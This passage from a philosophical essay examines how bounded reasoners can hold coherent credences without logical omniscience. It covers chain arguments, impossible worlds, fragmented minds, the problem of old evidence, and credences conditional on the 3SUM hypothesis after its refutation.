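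The neutral rate can also be higher for honest ignorance than for muddle. Suppose two people know that exactly one of the ten possible digits is correct. The first has a credence of 0.1 in each, and the second has 0.5 in each, so the second person's credences add up to 5. Every bet on a constant has a fixed result, so an opponent does best by betting only on the sentence where the credence is furthest from the truth. That distance is 0.9 for the first person and 0.5 for the second. Schervish and colleagues also allow dividing by the largest single stake instead of the total, which gives rates of 1.8 and 5 and so ranks the two correctly. Staffel's *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares measures of this kind with measures of the distance to the nearest coherent credences, and favours one particular Dutch book measure and the distance measure that corresponds to it.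 But even a measure that ranks these two people correctly gives the first a positive rate for not knowing a digit, whereas the knowledge-relative axioms allow the first person's credences and forbid only the second's.

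## Can easy logic be required without requiring all of it?

A theory that allows people to be uncertain about a distant digit of π should still not allow them to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo use the weather example to show that dropping every demand for coherence goes too far. The natural compromise is to sort entailments by difficulty and require people to respect only the easy ones. Anyone who understands the words would then have to be at least as confident in an obvious consequence of a sentence as in the sentence itself.

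This compromise fails, and the proof takes one line. Take a derivation whose lines A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ each follow from the one before by an obvious step. If credence never falls at any step, then P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ), and so P(A₁) ≤ P(Aₙ). But the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ may be very hard to see, because long proofs and calculations consist of obvious steps. (In most proofs a line depends on several earlier lines. Letting each Aₖ be the conjunction of everything established so far turns any such proof into a chain.)

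The argument also works backwards. If someone is certain of the axioms of arithmetic but has a credence of 0.5 in a remote theorem, their credence must fall by 0.5 between the axioms and the theorem. In a proof of 1,000 steps, it could fall by 0.0005 at each step, too little to notice, but every drop breaks the rule about obvious entailments. Redefining "obvious" doesn't help unless the new definition prevents obvious steps from leading to anything difficult.

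The proof uses nothing from probability theory except that credences are numbers, so it also applies to Dogramaci's separate rule for entailment, which covers every entailment a person can know. People can know each step of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem once they look at it, so anyone with a credence in every line would have to be as confident of the theorem as of the axioms. Dogramaci's rule avoids this result only because it is limited to sentences the person has considered or ought to have considered, and hardly anyone has considered the intermediate lines.

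### Subtly impossible worlds

Pettigrew's assignments that break the laws of logic belong to a tradition that goes back to 1975, when the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka suggested describing limited reasoners with impossible worlds. These are descriptions of the world that break the laws of logic but that the reasoner has not ruled out. Skipper and Bjerring restate the idea for credences by calculating the credence in a sentence as the sum of the probabilities of the open worlds where it is true, much as Pettigrew's norm does.

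How much logic the theory requires depends on which impossible worlds it admits. If any set of sentences counts as a world, then "it is sunny and windy" can be true where "it is sunny" is not, and credences can ignore logic completely. Some philosophers require impossible worlds to obey a weaker logic, such as intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "A or not-A" as a general law. People then have to be omniscient about the weaker logic, which nobody is.

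A better theory would admit worlds that break the laws of logic subtly and exclude those that break them blatantly. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, proves that this cannot be done if every world must contain, for each sentence in the language, either that sentence or its negation. Bjerring calls a world blatantly impossible if it contains some sentence and its negation, or if applying a rule of inference once would produce such a pair.

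For example, suppose a world contains A, B, "if A, then if B then C" and not-C. The inconsistency looks subtle because it takes two steps to find, first deriving "if B then C" and then C. However, the world must also contain either "if B then C" or its negation. If it contains "if B then C", then B yields C in one step, which contradicts not-C. If it contains the negation, then A yields "if B then C" in one step, which contradicts the negation. The world is blatantly impossible in both cases.

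The general proof is similar. Bjerring's language forms complex sentences with "not" and "if … then". A set of these sentences is consistent if it meets two conditions. It contains exactly one of each sentence and its negation, and it contains "if A then B" exactly when it lacks A or contains B. An impossible world that leaves nothing open must therefore have one of three defects:

1. It contains a sentence and its negation, which is already a contradiction.
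2. It contains "if A then B" and A, but lacks B. It must then contain not-B, while one step from the first two sentences yields B.
3. It lacks "if A then B", although it lacks A or contains B. It must then contain the negation of "if A then B", which yields both A and not-B in one step. One of these contradicts something in the world.

Skipper and Bjerring give a version of the argument that doesn't need the condition about leaving nothing open. Suppose every world must contain all the trivial consequences of what it contains. If a world contains A but lacks some remote consequence of A, then the derivation of that consequence includes a line that the world lacks but that follows trivially from lines it contains, so the world violates the requirement. This is the chain argument applied to the contents of worlds instead of credences.

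Worlds that give some sentences no truth value can avoid Bjerring's result, and Pettigrew's do, because his assignments need values only for the sentences in which the agent has a credence. An agent who always rules out blatant contradictions but has no credence in "if B then C" can still treat as possible an assignment where A, B and "if A, then if B then C" are true and C is false. Once the agent forms a credence in "if B then C", the assignment has to give it a value, and either value makes the contradiction blatant. This is like writing out the middle lines of a proof, except that the agent only needs to have an opinion about each line, even if it formed those opinions years apart and never compared them.

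### The chain within the repair

The same problem arises for Hacking. His axioms make certainty spread along a chain of easy steps, although on his view knowledge does not spread this way, because he refused to assume that people know even the simplest consequences of what they know.

Suppose an agent knows p and knows that "p and not-q" is false. The agent also knows two elementary facts, that "q and not-q" is false and that "q or not-q" is true. The agent may never have put these facts together, and so may still not know q in the examiner's sense of "know". But these facts are all an agent needs to know to respect the entailment from p to q, so the knowledge-relative axioms require P(p) ≤ P(q). Since the agent knows p, P(p) = 1, so P(q) = 1.

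The next step starts from P(q) = 1, whether or not the agent knows q. If the agent knows that "q and not-r" is false, along with the two elementary facts about r, then P(r) = 1 by the same reasoning. A chain of n steps needs 3n + 1 pieces of knowledge. A 100-step proof therefore needs 301, all of them easy, and the agent need never have thought about any two steps together.

The axioms can therefore require certainty about a theorem that the agent doesn't know and has no idea how to prove. They are still consistent, because whatever anyone knows is true, and so credence 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood would always satisfy all three. But the repair was supposed to require certainty only about what the agent knows. Although Hacking kept the consequences of knowledge out of his definition of knowledge, the addition rule can require certainty about them anyway. Skipper and Bjerring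 complain that his principles are too weak, which is true for an agent who has noticed very little, but the principles are also too strong for an agent who knows many separate steps.

A defender could say that nobody should be completely certain of every step. By the ordinary rules of probability, if someone has a credence of 0.001 that A is true and B is false, their credence can fall by up to 0.001 between A and B. After 1,000 such steps, even a person who was certain of the first line could have any credence in the last. Such doubt is reasonable in a long calculation done by hand, but it means giving up the second axiom, which assigns credence 1 to whatever the agent knows a priori. It also doesn't help with short chains where nobody seriously doubts any step.

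### What does the binary bettor know?

In one of Hacking's examples, a man bets on the products of binary numbers. He might be asked whether 1011 times 1101 is 10001111 (in ordinary notation, whether 11 times 13 is 143). He knows how to multiply in binary, by adding shifted copies of the first number, but he has not worked out this product. Whether the axioms allow him to be unsure of the answer depends on how we state what he knows.

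We could state what he knows as a general rule for multiplying. The third axiom applies only to pairs of sentences that he knows exclude each other. He has not considered whether the rule can be correct if the product is not 10001111, so the axioms leave his credence open. But we could also state what he knows as a list of particular facts. One is that the first two nonzero rows, 1011 and 101100, add up to 110111. Another is that if they do, adding the last row, 1011000, gives 10001111. If he knows both facts, and the elementary facts about the answer, he must be certain that the product is 10001111.

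The general rule more accurately describes a man who has not started the calculation. If an examiner asked him for the sum of the first two rows, he would have no answer. The chain argument therefore does not apply to Hacking's example at the outset, but it may apply halfway through. If the man has worked out the two facts on separate scraps of paper and not yet put them together, the axioms already require him to be certain.

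The same question arises for the googolth digit of π. A person who understands addition can do any one column of a sum. If understanding the rule counted as knowing every instance of it, they would know every step of the calculation in advance, and the axioms would again fix their credence that the digit is odd at 1 or 0. To allow a credence of one half, the repair has to count as known only the steps the person has considered.

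### Ruling everything out without noticing

In Pettigrew's version, a chain of ten steps connects eleven sentences, which have 2,048 possible assignments of truth values. Learning that each sentence implies the next rules out all but twelve, because every sentence after a true one must also be true. Learning that the first sentence is true then leaves only the assignment where all eleven are true, so Pettigrew's norm now requires the agent to be certain of the last sentence.

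Pettigrew calls this kind of objection "revenge", and he replied that nobody can rule out all these worlds without realising it. The same answer applies to the chain as to the logic puzzle whose clues leave only one arrangement. The agent noticed each of the eleven discoveries, but seeing which possibilities remain after all eleven takes further reasoning, and that reasoning gets longer as the chain does.

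Each of the other assignments breaks at least one step or makes the first sentence false, so an agent who has learned the first sentence and all ten steps has ruled them all out, even without doing this reasoning. For example, learning the fourth step rules out every assignment that breaks it, whatever the agent thinks about the other nine. Pettigrew might respond that the agent hasn't ruled out these assignments until they do the reasoning. But then someone could learn an easy entailment without ruling out the worlds where it fails, and the norm would no longer require easy logic. Pettigrew's norm therefore can't represent someone who has learned eleven facts and combined only three.

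### Limiting the language

In 2004, Haim Gaifman proposed local algebras, which require coherence only among a limited set of sentences that the agent is reasoning with. If the middle lines of a proof are missing from that set, the agent can accept the premises without having to accept the conclusion. Daniel Garber had suggested something similar in 1983, with a separate language for each problem a person is working on.

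Skipper and Bjerring object that Garber's local languages still contain every sentence that can be built from their basic sentences with "and", "or" and "not". Even a small vocabulary produces very complicated logical truths. Five unrelated sentences yield more than four billion combinations, no two of them equivalent, and each can be written in endless ways. Eells observed that it is inappropriate to demand certainty about all the logical truths of such a language.

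Elga and Rayo, inspired by Gaifman, limit the requirement further, to the sentences a person is attending to and their simplest combinations. Even this can be demanding, as in an example they credit to Dogramaci. A poker player is about to receive a card from a shuffled deck and has a credence of 4/52 that it is an ace, 13/52 that it is a heart and 1/52 that it is the ace of hearts. The condition requires a credence of exactly 16/52 that the card is an ace or a heart. We would often not call a player irrational for being slightly off, because working out 4 + 13 − 1 takes some thought. Elga and Rayo accept this limitation of their simple model and expect a realistic account of what people find obvious to be too messy for a neat mathematical definition.

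Skipper and Bjerring also doubt that reasoners are limited by having a small language. Most people who fail to find a proof understand all the words in it. They lack the time and ability to reason with those words, and removing sentences from their language does not represent this.

### Reasoning as an ability

Skipper and Bjerring accept that no condition on a person's credences at a single time will separate easy logic from hard logic. They instead describe what credences a person can reach by reasoning. They had taken the same approach to all-or-nothing belief in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*.

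Each person has a list of inference rules and a number n, the most steps of inference they can perform. A sentence A "n-entails" a sentence B if someone could derive B from A in at most n steps with those rules. The open worlds can be as illogical as one likes. When a person reasons, each impossible world among them may gain sentences that follow from its contents within n steps, but its probability stays the same.

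Suppose a person has three impossible worlds open, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. "It's raining" is true in the first two and false in the third. "It's raining or snowing" is true only in the second. The person's credence in rain is therefore 0.7, but their credence in "rain or snow" is only 0.2. One step of reasoning from "rain" adds "rain or snow" to the first world, which raises their credence in "rain or snow" to 0.7.

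This is an instance of the preservation theorem that Skipper and Bjerring prove. If A n-entails B and a person has credence x in A, then some reasoning process of at most n steps brings them to a credence of at least x in B. They also prove that a person can become certain of anything they can derive from no premises in n steps.

The theorem avoids the chain argument because n-entailment is not transitive. If A leads to B in ten steps and B leads to C in another ten, getting from A to C may take twenty, which is too many for a person who can do only ten. This person could rest after reaching B and then go on to C, so n must measure what someone can do before some deadline. Watson's n is very small when noon is seconds away, and the theory does not require him to be certain of the solution to Moriarty's problem.

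Admitting such illogical worlds creates a problem for the standard definition of conditional credence, which divides the credence in "A and B" by the credence in B. "A and B" may now be false in a world where A and B are both true. Skipper and Bjerring instead divide the probability of the worlds where A and B are both true by the probability of the worlds where B is true. Bayes' theorem still follows from this definition. The usual correspondence between "and" and the overlap of two sets of worlds holds only in a weaker form, which allows for an extra step of reasoning.

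The philosophers Franz Berto and Mark Jago raise a more serious objection, that the theory describes what people can infer rather than what they should. Skipper and Bjerring can express what a person will believe no matter which process of up to n steps they carry out. But making no inferences counts as such a process, so this is just what the person already believes. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if people are obliged to do only what they can, a theory of their abilities at least sets limits on their obligations. They also doubt that a formal theory should oblige anyone to make particular inferences. Someone who drew every conclusion within reach would fill their mind with trivialities, just as someone who gathered all the available evidence would end up with a lot of junk.

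The comparison with evidence is convincing for useless inferences. Nobody has to infer from "it's raining" that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. But a person with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.2 in "rain or snow" already has opinions about both sentences, and they clash. Under the theory, this person may remove the clash in one step but doesn't have to, so the theory gives no grounds for criticizing someone who leaves the credences as they are.

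Pettigrew can still criticise this person, because he thinks people should reason about logic when they can expect the benefits to outweigh the effort, and seeing that rain implies "rain or snow" takes almost none. He considers his account complementary to Skipper and Bjerring's, which could describe how people reach logical conclusions, while his describes how they should respond to them. Pettigrew doesn't have to define which truths are easy, and he can be stricter with a logic teacher than with a first-year student. However, his account requires people to think, and it doesn't limit their credences until they have done so.

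Wójcik (2025), in *From Potential to Actual Knowledge*, also separates what people could know from what they do know, and builds a probabilistic logic of actual knowledge for agents with limited deductive ability. The distinction is useful, but a theory of credence still has to choose between the two. If potential knowledge includes everything that follows from what a person knows, basing credences on it requires logical omniscience again. Basing them on actual knowledge using Hacking's axioms brings back the problem of the chain, because a person can actually know every step.

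### Several credence functions in one mind

Elga and Rayo give up the assumption that a person has only one set of credences at a time. They imagine two people trying to fill in the four blanks before "MT" to make an English word. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one thinks of it. The other can access this information when writing an essay or answering "Does 'dreamt' end in MT?", but not when solving the puzzle.

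Elga and Rayo represent such a person with a table of probability functions, one for each kind of situation. The person should choose the option with the highest expected value according to the function for their current situation. Each function obeys the standard axioms, but words such as "and" work differently in some of the possible worlds to which it assigns probabilities. It can therefore give "it is sunny and windy" a higher probability than "it is sunny" if the person is not attending to both sentences. When they are attending to both, they must treat "and" correctly.

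Elga and Rayo require easy logic without requiring all of it. A competent person must respect each obvious entailment in some situation, but no single situation has to contain the whole chain of entailments. Their example is the logician Gottlob Frege, who in 1902 received a letter from Bertrand Russell showing that his system was inconsistent. Frege understood his axioms and could recognise their obvious consequences when he attended to them, but he had not attended to the instance Russell pointed out.

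A new bet from Moriarty shows how the model works. For £5, he offers Watson a ticket that pays £100 if all three of these are true: (1) it is sunny and not windy, or it is sunny; (2) it is not both windy and sunny; and (3) it is sunny and windy, or it is windy. If Watson initially assigns this a credence of 0.2, the ticket looks like a bargain. But if he considers the parts one at a time, he will see that the first amounts to "it is sunny", the second rules out its being both sunny and windy, and the third amounts to "it is windy". Together they form a contradiction, so Watson should not buy the ticket.

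Bjerring and Tang argue in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (2023) that omniscience returns within each situation. If a person's information in one situation includes some premises and some rules of inference, every conclusion that follows from the premises by those rules is true in all the worlds left open in that situation. The person therefore knows all these conclusions, however long the derivations. Even two premises and the rules for two logical words yield some conclusions that are far too complicated for anyone to see.

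Elga and Rayo could prevent this by dividing the mind so finely that premises and rules rarely occur together, but then the model could no longer guarantee even the simplest inferences. Their actual model provides information only about the particular sentences a person is attending to, and never a general rule. Bjerring and Tang reply that first-year logic students learn and use general rules, so a model of ordinary people should allow for this knowledge.

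The objection is a good one, but it doesn't apply in the same way to Hacking. He tracks knowledge sentence by sentence, so the binary bettor can know a general rule without knowing its instances. Elga and Rayo track it with possible worlds, and in any world where a general rule holds, all its instances hold too. Using possible worlds makes their separate probability functions orderly, but it also makes it hard to represent someone who knows a rule and has not applied it.

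Memory is a further difficulty. In Elga and Rayo's simple model, once logical information becomes obvious in one situation, it is available in all of them, and the person never forgets it. Someone who considers the ten steps of a proof on ten different days therefore ends up with all ten in every row of the table, and must be as confident of the conclusion as of the first line. Elga and Rayo say a more general model would probably not update every row and could allow for forgetting. Such a model would need to specify which information stays available in which situations.

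### Knowing the facts and failing to use them

Schwarz thinks that these theories mostly misdescribe the problem. In the hard cases, people already have the information but fail to put it into a usable form. His example is a poor chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend could explain the mistake by pointing out facts the player already knew: the opponent can now move a bishop to a certain square, there are only two possible replies, and each leads to checkmate.

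Schwarz also gives the example of explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, or 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number is divisible by 3 exactly when a + b is. For instance, 57 is 45 + 12. Schwarz says that his daughter already knew all of this and that the explanation only made it explicit.

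These are short chains of facts that nobody doubts, so a small uncertainty at each step can't explain why people miss the conclusion. Schwarz doesn't think impossible worlds explain it either. If the chess player gave some credence to an impossible world where the move was safe, it is unclear what that world would be like. Perhaps the bishop can't move there or the player has a third reply, but the player believed neither. Defenders of impossible worlds can answer that such a world need only contain the sentence "this move is safe" along with everything else the player believed. That gives the right credences but doesn't explain why the player didn't see the threat.

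Schwarz finds the idea of a divided mind more promising, but still too crude. Typically, a person can combine two or three of the relevant facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight. Dividing facts between separate compartments doesn't capture this, because any two of them may be easy to bring together. Skipper and Bjerring's limit on the number of steps comes closer, although it treats all steps as equally hard. Schwarz points out that people store information in many formats, and can fail to retrieve it because it is difficult to convert or because the relevant part of memory is badly organised.

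If Schwarz is right, a list of what an agent knows does not determine which credences are reasonable for that agent. Two chess players can know the same rules and see the same position, yet only one can work out the threat before the clock runs out. If both know every step, the knowledge-relative axioms give them the same credences, which is too strict for the slower player. Relaxing the axioms in the right place would require a measure of how much of what they know each player can combine in the time available. Schwarz wants a measure that avoids detailed assumptions about how a particular mind works, and he is not sure that one exists.

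## What should change when something is proved?

In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity allows. The unexplained part is about 43 arcseconds a century on modern figures, or roughly an eightieth of a degree. In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, accounts for it, and physicists have treated the result as strong evidence for the theory ever since.

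Conditionalisation can't explain why. Let H be general relativity and E the statement about Mercury's orbit. The credence in H given E is P(H and E) divided by P(E). By 1915 physicists had been certain of E for decades, so P(E) was 1, P(H and E) was the same as P(H), and the result was P(H). Under conditionalisation, then, evidence that everyone already has can't support anything. Clark Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in his 1980 book *Theory and Evidence*, as one of his reasons for not being a Bayesian.

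### Learning that a theory entails the evidence

In 1983 Daniel Garber replied that Einstein did learn something in November 1915: that his theory entails the orbit. A logically omniscient physicist could not have learned this, so Garber changed the framework to allow such learning. As Skipper and Bjerring explain, he added sentences of the form "H entails E" to the physicist's language and treated them as atomic. The axioms then allow "H entails E" any credence from 0 to 1, just as they do for "it is raining".

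Suppose, as Pettigrew does, that the physicist learns only that H is false or E is true. The physicist's credences would not change, because this rules out only the case where H is true and E is false, and a physicist who is certain of E already gives that case no credence. "H entails E" is a stronger claim, which can be false even when H and E are both true.

For someone certain of E, four cases are left. Here are two physicists' credences in them:

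| General relativity | "General relativity entails the orbit" | First physicist | Second physicist |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| true | false | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| false | true | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| false | false | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The first physicist starts with a credence of 0.3 in general relativity. Learning of the entailment leaves two cases, one where the theory is true and one where it is false. Each had a credence of 0.2, so the credence in the theory rises to 0.5. The second physicist's credence falls from 0.4 to 0.25. Garber proved that credences like the first physicist's are possible, but the second physicist's credences also satisfy the axioms. The second physicist might think the theory is more likely to be right if it does not explain Mercury's extra motion and something else does, such as unseen matter near the Sun.

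Richard Jeffrey found assumptions which guarantee that learning that H entails E raises the physicist's credence in H. Let X be "H entails E" and Y be "H entails that E is false". Suppose the physicist gives both some credence but knows they can't both hold, and that learning "X or Y", meaning that H has some definite implication about the orbit, would not lower their credence in H. Because the physicist is certain of E, they give no credence to H and Y both being true, so P(H given X or Y) = P(H and X) / (P(X) + P(Y)). Dropping P(Y) from the denominator gives P(H given X), which is larger than P(H given X or Y) and therefore larger than P(H).

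Strict entailment is hard to achieve in real physics, where calculations rely on approximations and on further assumptions about the Sun and the other planets. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson therefore replaced it with adequate explanation. There are four cases, depending on whether H explains the orbit and whether its rival does. Roughly, they assume that the physicist's credence in H is at least as high in either case where H explains the orbit as in either case where it doesn't. The credence in H given that H explains the orbit is an average over the first two cases, and the credence given that it doesn't is an average over the other two. The first average is higher because they make most of the comparisons strict, so learning that H explains the orbit supports H. The most debatable assumption is that credence in H is at least as high when both theories explain the orbit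 as when neither does. In 2020 Benjamin Eva and Hartmann proposed instead that a theory gains support when scientists become more confident that it is the only way to account for what they already know.

All this concerns the moment of discovery. A physicist who has known the theory, the orbit and the entailment for thirty years has nothing left to learn about them, but still thinks the orbit supports the theory. To solve this, Jan Sprenger (2015) redefines "the probability of E given H" as how strongly one should expect E supposing H is true, setting aside that anyone has observed E. Statisticians already reason this way. The probability of ten heads in a row given a fair coin is 1/1,024, even for someone who has just watched the coin land heads ten times. On this reading, a physicist's probability for the orbit can be below 1, but it is no longer the physicist's actual credence, and it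 can't be measured by the price they would pay for a bet.

Garber relaxed logical omniscience in only one place. His physicist may doubt that general relativity entails the orbit, but Eells objected that the physicist must still be certain of the other logical truths in the local language, however complicated. The knowledge-relative axioms don't require that certainty, so they suit Garber's idea better than his own framework did.

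### Bets on a proof

Pratt-Hartmann's *Conditionalization and Total Knowledge* sets out the usual argument for conditionalising, a Dutch book spread over time that relies on conditional bets. A ticket on H given X pays £1 if both are true, pays nothing if X is true and H is false, and refunds its price if X is false. The first physicist's credence in H given X is 0.5, so a fair price is 50p.

Suppose this physicist ignores the proof and keeps a credence of 0.3 in H after learning X. A bookmaker sells them the conditional ticket for 50p, along with a ticket that pays 20p if X is true. The second ticket costs 8p, because their credence in X is 0.4. If X is false, the bookmaker refunds the 50p and the physicist loses 8p. If X is true, the physicist makes 12p on the second ticket. The conditional ticket is now an ordinary ticket on H, which the physicist sells back for 30p, losing 20p on it and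 again 8p overall.

The bookmaker has to know that if X is true, the physicist will learn it and then name a price of 30p. This is a fair assumption if X is about tomorrow's weather. But general relativity entailed the orbit before Einstein did the calculation, and would have entailed it even if he had never done the calculation. If X is true and the physicist never finds out, there is no sale at 30p, so the loss is not guaranteed.

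Pratt-Hartmann finds the same gap in the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant picks the first of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host then opens the second door and shows that the prize isn't there. Conditionalising on "the prize is not behind the second door" gives the first and third doors a credence of 1/2 each, but conditionalising on "I have learned that it is not behind the second door" gives them 1/3 and 2/3. The second result is correct, because the host had to open the second door if the prize was behind the third, but would have opened it only half the time if the prize was behind the first.

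By the same reasoning, the physicist should conditionalise on "I have derived the orbit from the theory" and not just on "the theory entails the orbit". The two can change the physicist's beliefs differently, because someone who finds a derivation in one evening also learns that the derivation is easy, and may wonder why nobody found it sooner.

### Learning without a sentence

Garber's sentence, "H entails E", helps only if the physicist understands it. Pettigrew imagines someone who has credences in H, E and "H entails E", but hasn't realised how the third is related to the other two. To understand it, she must rule out only the case where H is true, E is false and "H entails E" is true. None of her three sentences is false in that case alone, so learning that one of them is true wouldn't be enough. She could form a new sentence that denies exactly this combination, but until she realised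 what it meant, it would be true in some of her open cases and false in others, and she would have the same problem.

Pettigrew's solution is superconditioning. His norm already requires credences to be a weighted average of the truth values in the open cases. When the agent rules some cases out, superconditioning removes their weight and scales up the rest proportionally so that they add up to 1. This is ordinary conditionalisation applied to the weights, even though the agent may have no credence in the individual cases.

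In Pettigrew's example, an agent has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B", and understands how the three sentences are related. The agent then completes a truth table and learns that A and B are not both true.

| Open case | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

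The weights before the proof add up to the original credences. For example, A is true in the first two cases, and 2/12 + 1/12 = 1/4. Once the proof rules out the first case, the remaining weights total 10/12, so dividing each by 10/12 gives the last column. The new credences are 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in "A or B".

Some of the standard arguments for conditionalisation don't extend to this rule, because they depend on calculating which way of updating the agent should expect to give the best results, and that requires a credence in every open case. The Dutch book argument and one version of the accuracy argument do extend to it. Pettigrew shows that an agent's credences, together with a plan for changing them, avoid a sure loss exactly when some set of weights makes the plan an instance of superconditioning.

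It matters that *some* set of weights is enough. In the example above there was no choice, because three credences and the requirement that the weights add up to 1 are enough to fix four weights. Now suppose the agent has a credence of 1/2 in each of A, B and C, knows nothing about how they are related, and has all eight assignments open. The agent then learns that C is "A or B". Here are three sets of weights that fit the original credences:

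- If each of the eight assignments has a weight of 1/8, four survive. The credence in A stays at 1/2 and the credence in C rises to 3/4.
- Suppose the assignment where A and C are true and B is false has a weight of 1/2, and the one where only B is true has the other 1/2. The second makes B true and "A or B" false, so the agent rules it out and becomes certain of A.
- Suppose the assignment where B and C are true and A is false has a weight of 1/2, and the one where only A is true has the other 1/2. The agent again rules out the second, and the credence in A drops to 0.

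Mixing the last two sets gives every value in between. For example, weights of 0.35 on each assignment in the second set and 0.15 on each in the third give A a credence of 0.7. Superconditioning therefore permits any credence in A, even though the agent has learned only how C is built from A and B, which seems to be no reason to change their credence in A.

The rule does require the credence in C to be at least 1/2. The credences in A and C added up to 1 before. At most one of A and C is true in each of the four assignments that the agent rules out, so removing those assignments can't bring the sum below 1. Since C must now be at least as probable as A, its credence must be at least half of that sum.

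The agent could avoid this indeterminacy by having a credence in every combination of truth values, as the standard theory assumes. But that requires eight credences for three sentences and over a billion for thirty, too many for a bounded agent. With fewer credences, the agent needs a further principle for choosing among the weights.

### Assuming something that turns out to be false

Computer scientists have spent decades proving what would follow from the 3SUM hypothesis, which is now known to be false. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the hypothesis is that no method can reduce the exponent below 2. *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses* (Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2022) traces the hypothesis's use as an assumption to work in geometry by Anka Gajentaan and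 Mark Overmars.

One of the results is about whether any three of n points lie on a line. Three different numbers a, b and c add up to 0 exactly when the points (a, a³), (b, b³) and (c, c³) lie on a line, so a fast test for three points on a line would give a fast way to find three different numbers that add up to 0. If the 3SUM hypothesis is true, there is no such test. Theorems like this were still appearing in 2026. In February, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues (2026) called the hypothesis central to their field in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*. In June, Pant and Williams (2026) noted in *Beating Trivial Time for Tricky Triangle Tasks* that if the hypothesis is true, the running times of the obvious methods for several problems about triangles in networks have the best possible exponent.

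Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted the hypothesis in October, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with an algorithm that Claude, an AI model developed by Anthropic, had discovered. The algorithm takes about n^1.9992 steps, which is a tiny saving in practice. Even ignoring its enormous overheads, n would need 377 digits before the algorithm halved the number of steps. The hypothesis is still false, because it ruled out any improvement in the exponent.

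A logically omniscient agent would have had a credence of 0 in the hypothesis all along, so its credence in anything given the hypothesis is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Pratt-Hartmann's refundable tickets don't solve this, because any price is fair for a ticket that is certain to be refunded. Using the credence in "the hypothesis is false or the test for points on a line is slow" doesn't solve it either. The agent is certain of this and equally certain of "the hypothesis is false or the test is fast", even though computer scientists had proved something about slowness that they had not proved about speed.

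The knowledge-relative axioms can describe a computer scientist who knew the theorem about points on a line before October and was fairly confident of the hypothesis:

| 3SUM hypothesis | Testing for three points on a line takes about n² steps | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.90 | 0 |
| false | true | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| false | false | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The theorem rules out the fourth combination, so the credence that the test is slow falls from 0.95 to 0.5. The second number depends entirely on how the scientist had divided their credence between the last two rows, which the theorem doesn't affect. Alman and Vassilevska Williams draw the same conclusion without numbers, writing that such theorems no longer give evidence of hardness and that nobody knows whether a faster test for points on a line exists. For problems equivalent to 3SUM, such as finding three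 evenly spaced numbers in a list, the scientist should have given the second row a credence of 0. A faster algorithm for these problems now exists.

These theorems are still useful. Each contains a method for turning one problem into another, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams used such methods to find faster algorithms for dozens of problems. Some of the theorems also hold under a weaker assumption. A test for points on a line that took n^1.99 steps would give a 3SUM algorithm faster than the new one, so a scientist who doubts that 3SUM can be solved that quickly still has a reason to doubt that such a test exists.

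Researchers had tried to protect their results against a false assumption. In *Matching triangles and basing hardness on an extremely popular conjecture*, Abboud, Vassilevska Williams and Yu (2015) noted that most results of this kind rested on one of three hypotheses, each with only circumstantial support. They looked for results that would hold if at least one of the three was true. Someone who had a credence of 0.9 in each hypothesis and treated them as independent would have had a credence of 0.999 that at least one was true.

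Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the second hypothesis, which was about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, with the same algorithm that refuted the first. Later in October, The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The third hypothesis implies it, so a disproof would refute the third as well. A careful reader could have partly avoided the mistake of treating the hypotheses as independent, because computer scientists had long known that a fast algorithm for one particular triangle problem would refute the first two together. Experts also differed about how likely the exponential time hypothesis was. Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted it, while Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed it with Russell Impagliazzo, was surprised. Any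 theory that gives everyone a credence of 0 in advance cannot represent such differences.

### Conditional credence in impossible worlds

The scientist's first row describes an impossible world, since the 3SUM hypothesis contradicts a theorem. Skipper and Bjerring replaced the usual formula for conditional credence because of such worlds. Suppose the 0.9 in the first row is divided between two worlds. Both contain the hypothesis and the claim that the test is slow, but only one, with a weight of 0.3, contains the sentence that joins the two with "and". Under the usual formula, the credence that the test is slow given the hypothesis is 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. Skipper and Bjerring's formula counts worlds that contain both sentences separately, and gives 0.9/0.9, or 1, which is the right answer for someone who knows the theorem.

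Their account has trouble when somebody refutes the hypothesis. Since reasoning in their framework only adds sentences to impossible worlds, it can never lower a credence. If the scientist works through the refutation, every world comes to contain "the 3SUM hypothesis is false", so the credence in that sentence rises to 1, but the credence in the hypothesis stays at 0.9.

The obvious remedy is to discard any world that ends up containing both a sentence and its negation, then scale up the remaining weights as Pettigrew does. The scientist's credence in the hypothesis then drops to 0, as it should. But the hypothesis is true in none of the remaining worlds, so credences conditional on the hypothesis are undefined again, and bounded agents can have them only until they find the refutation.

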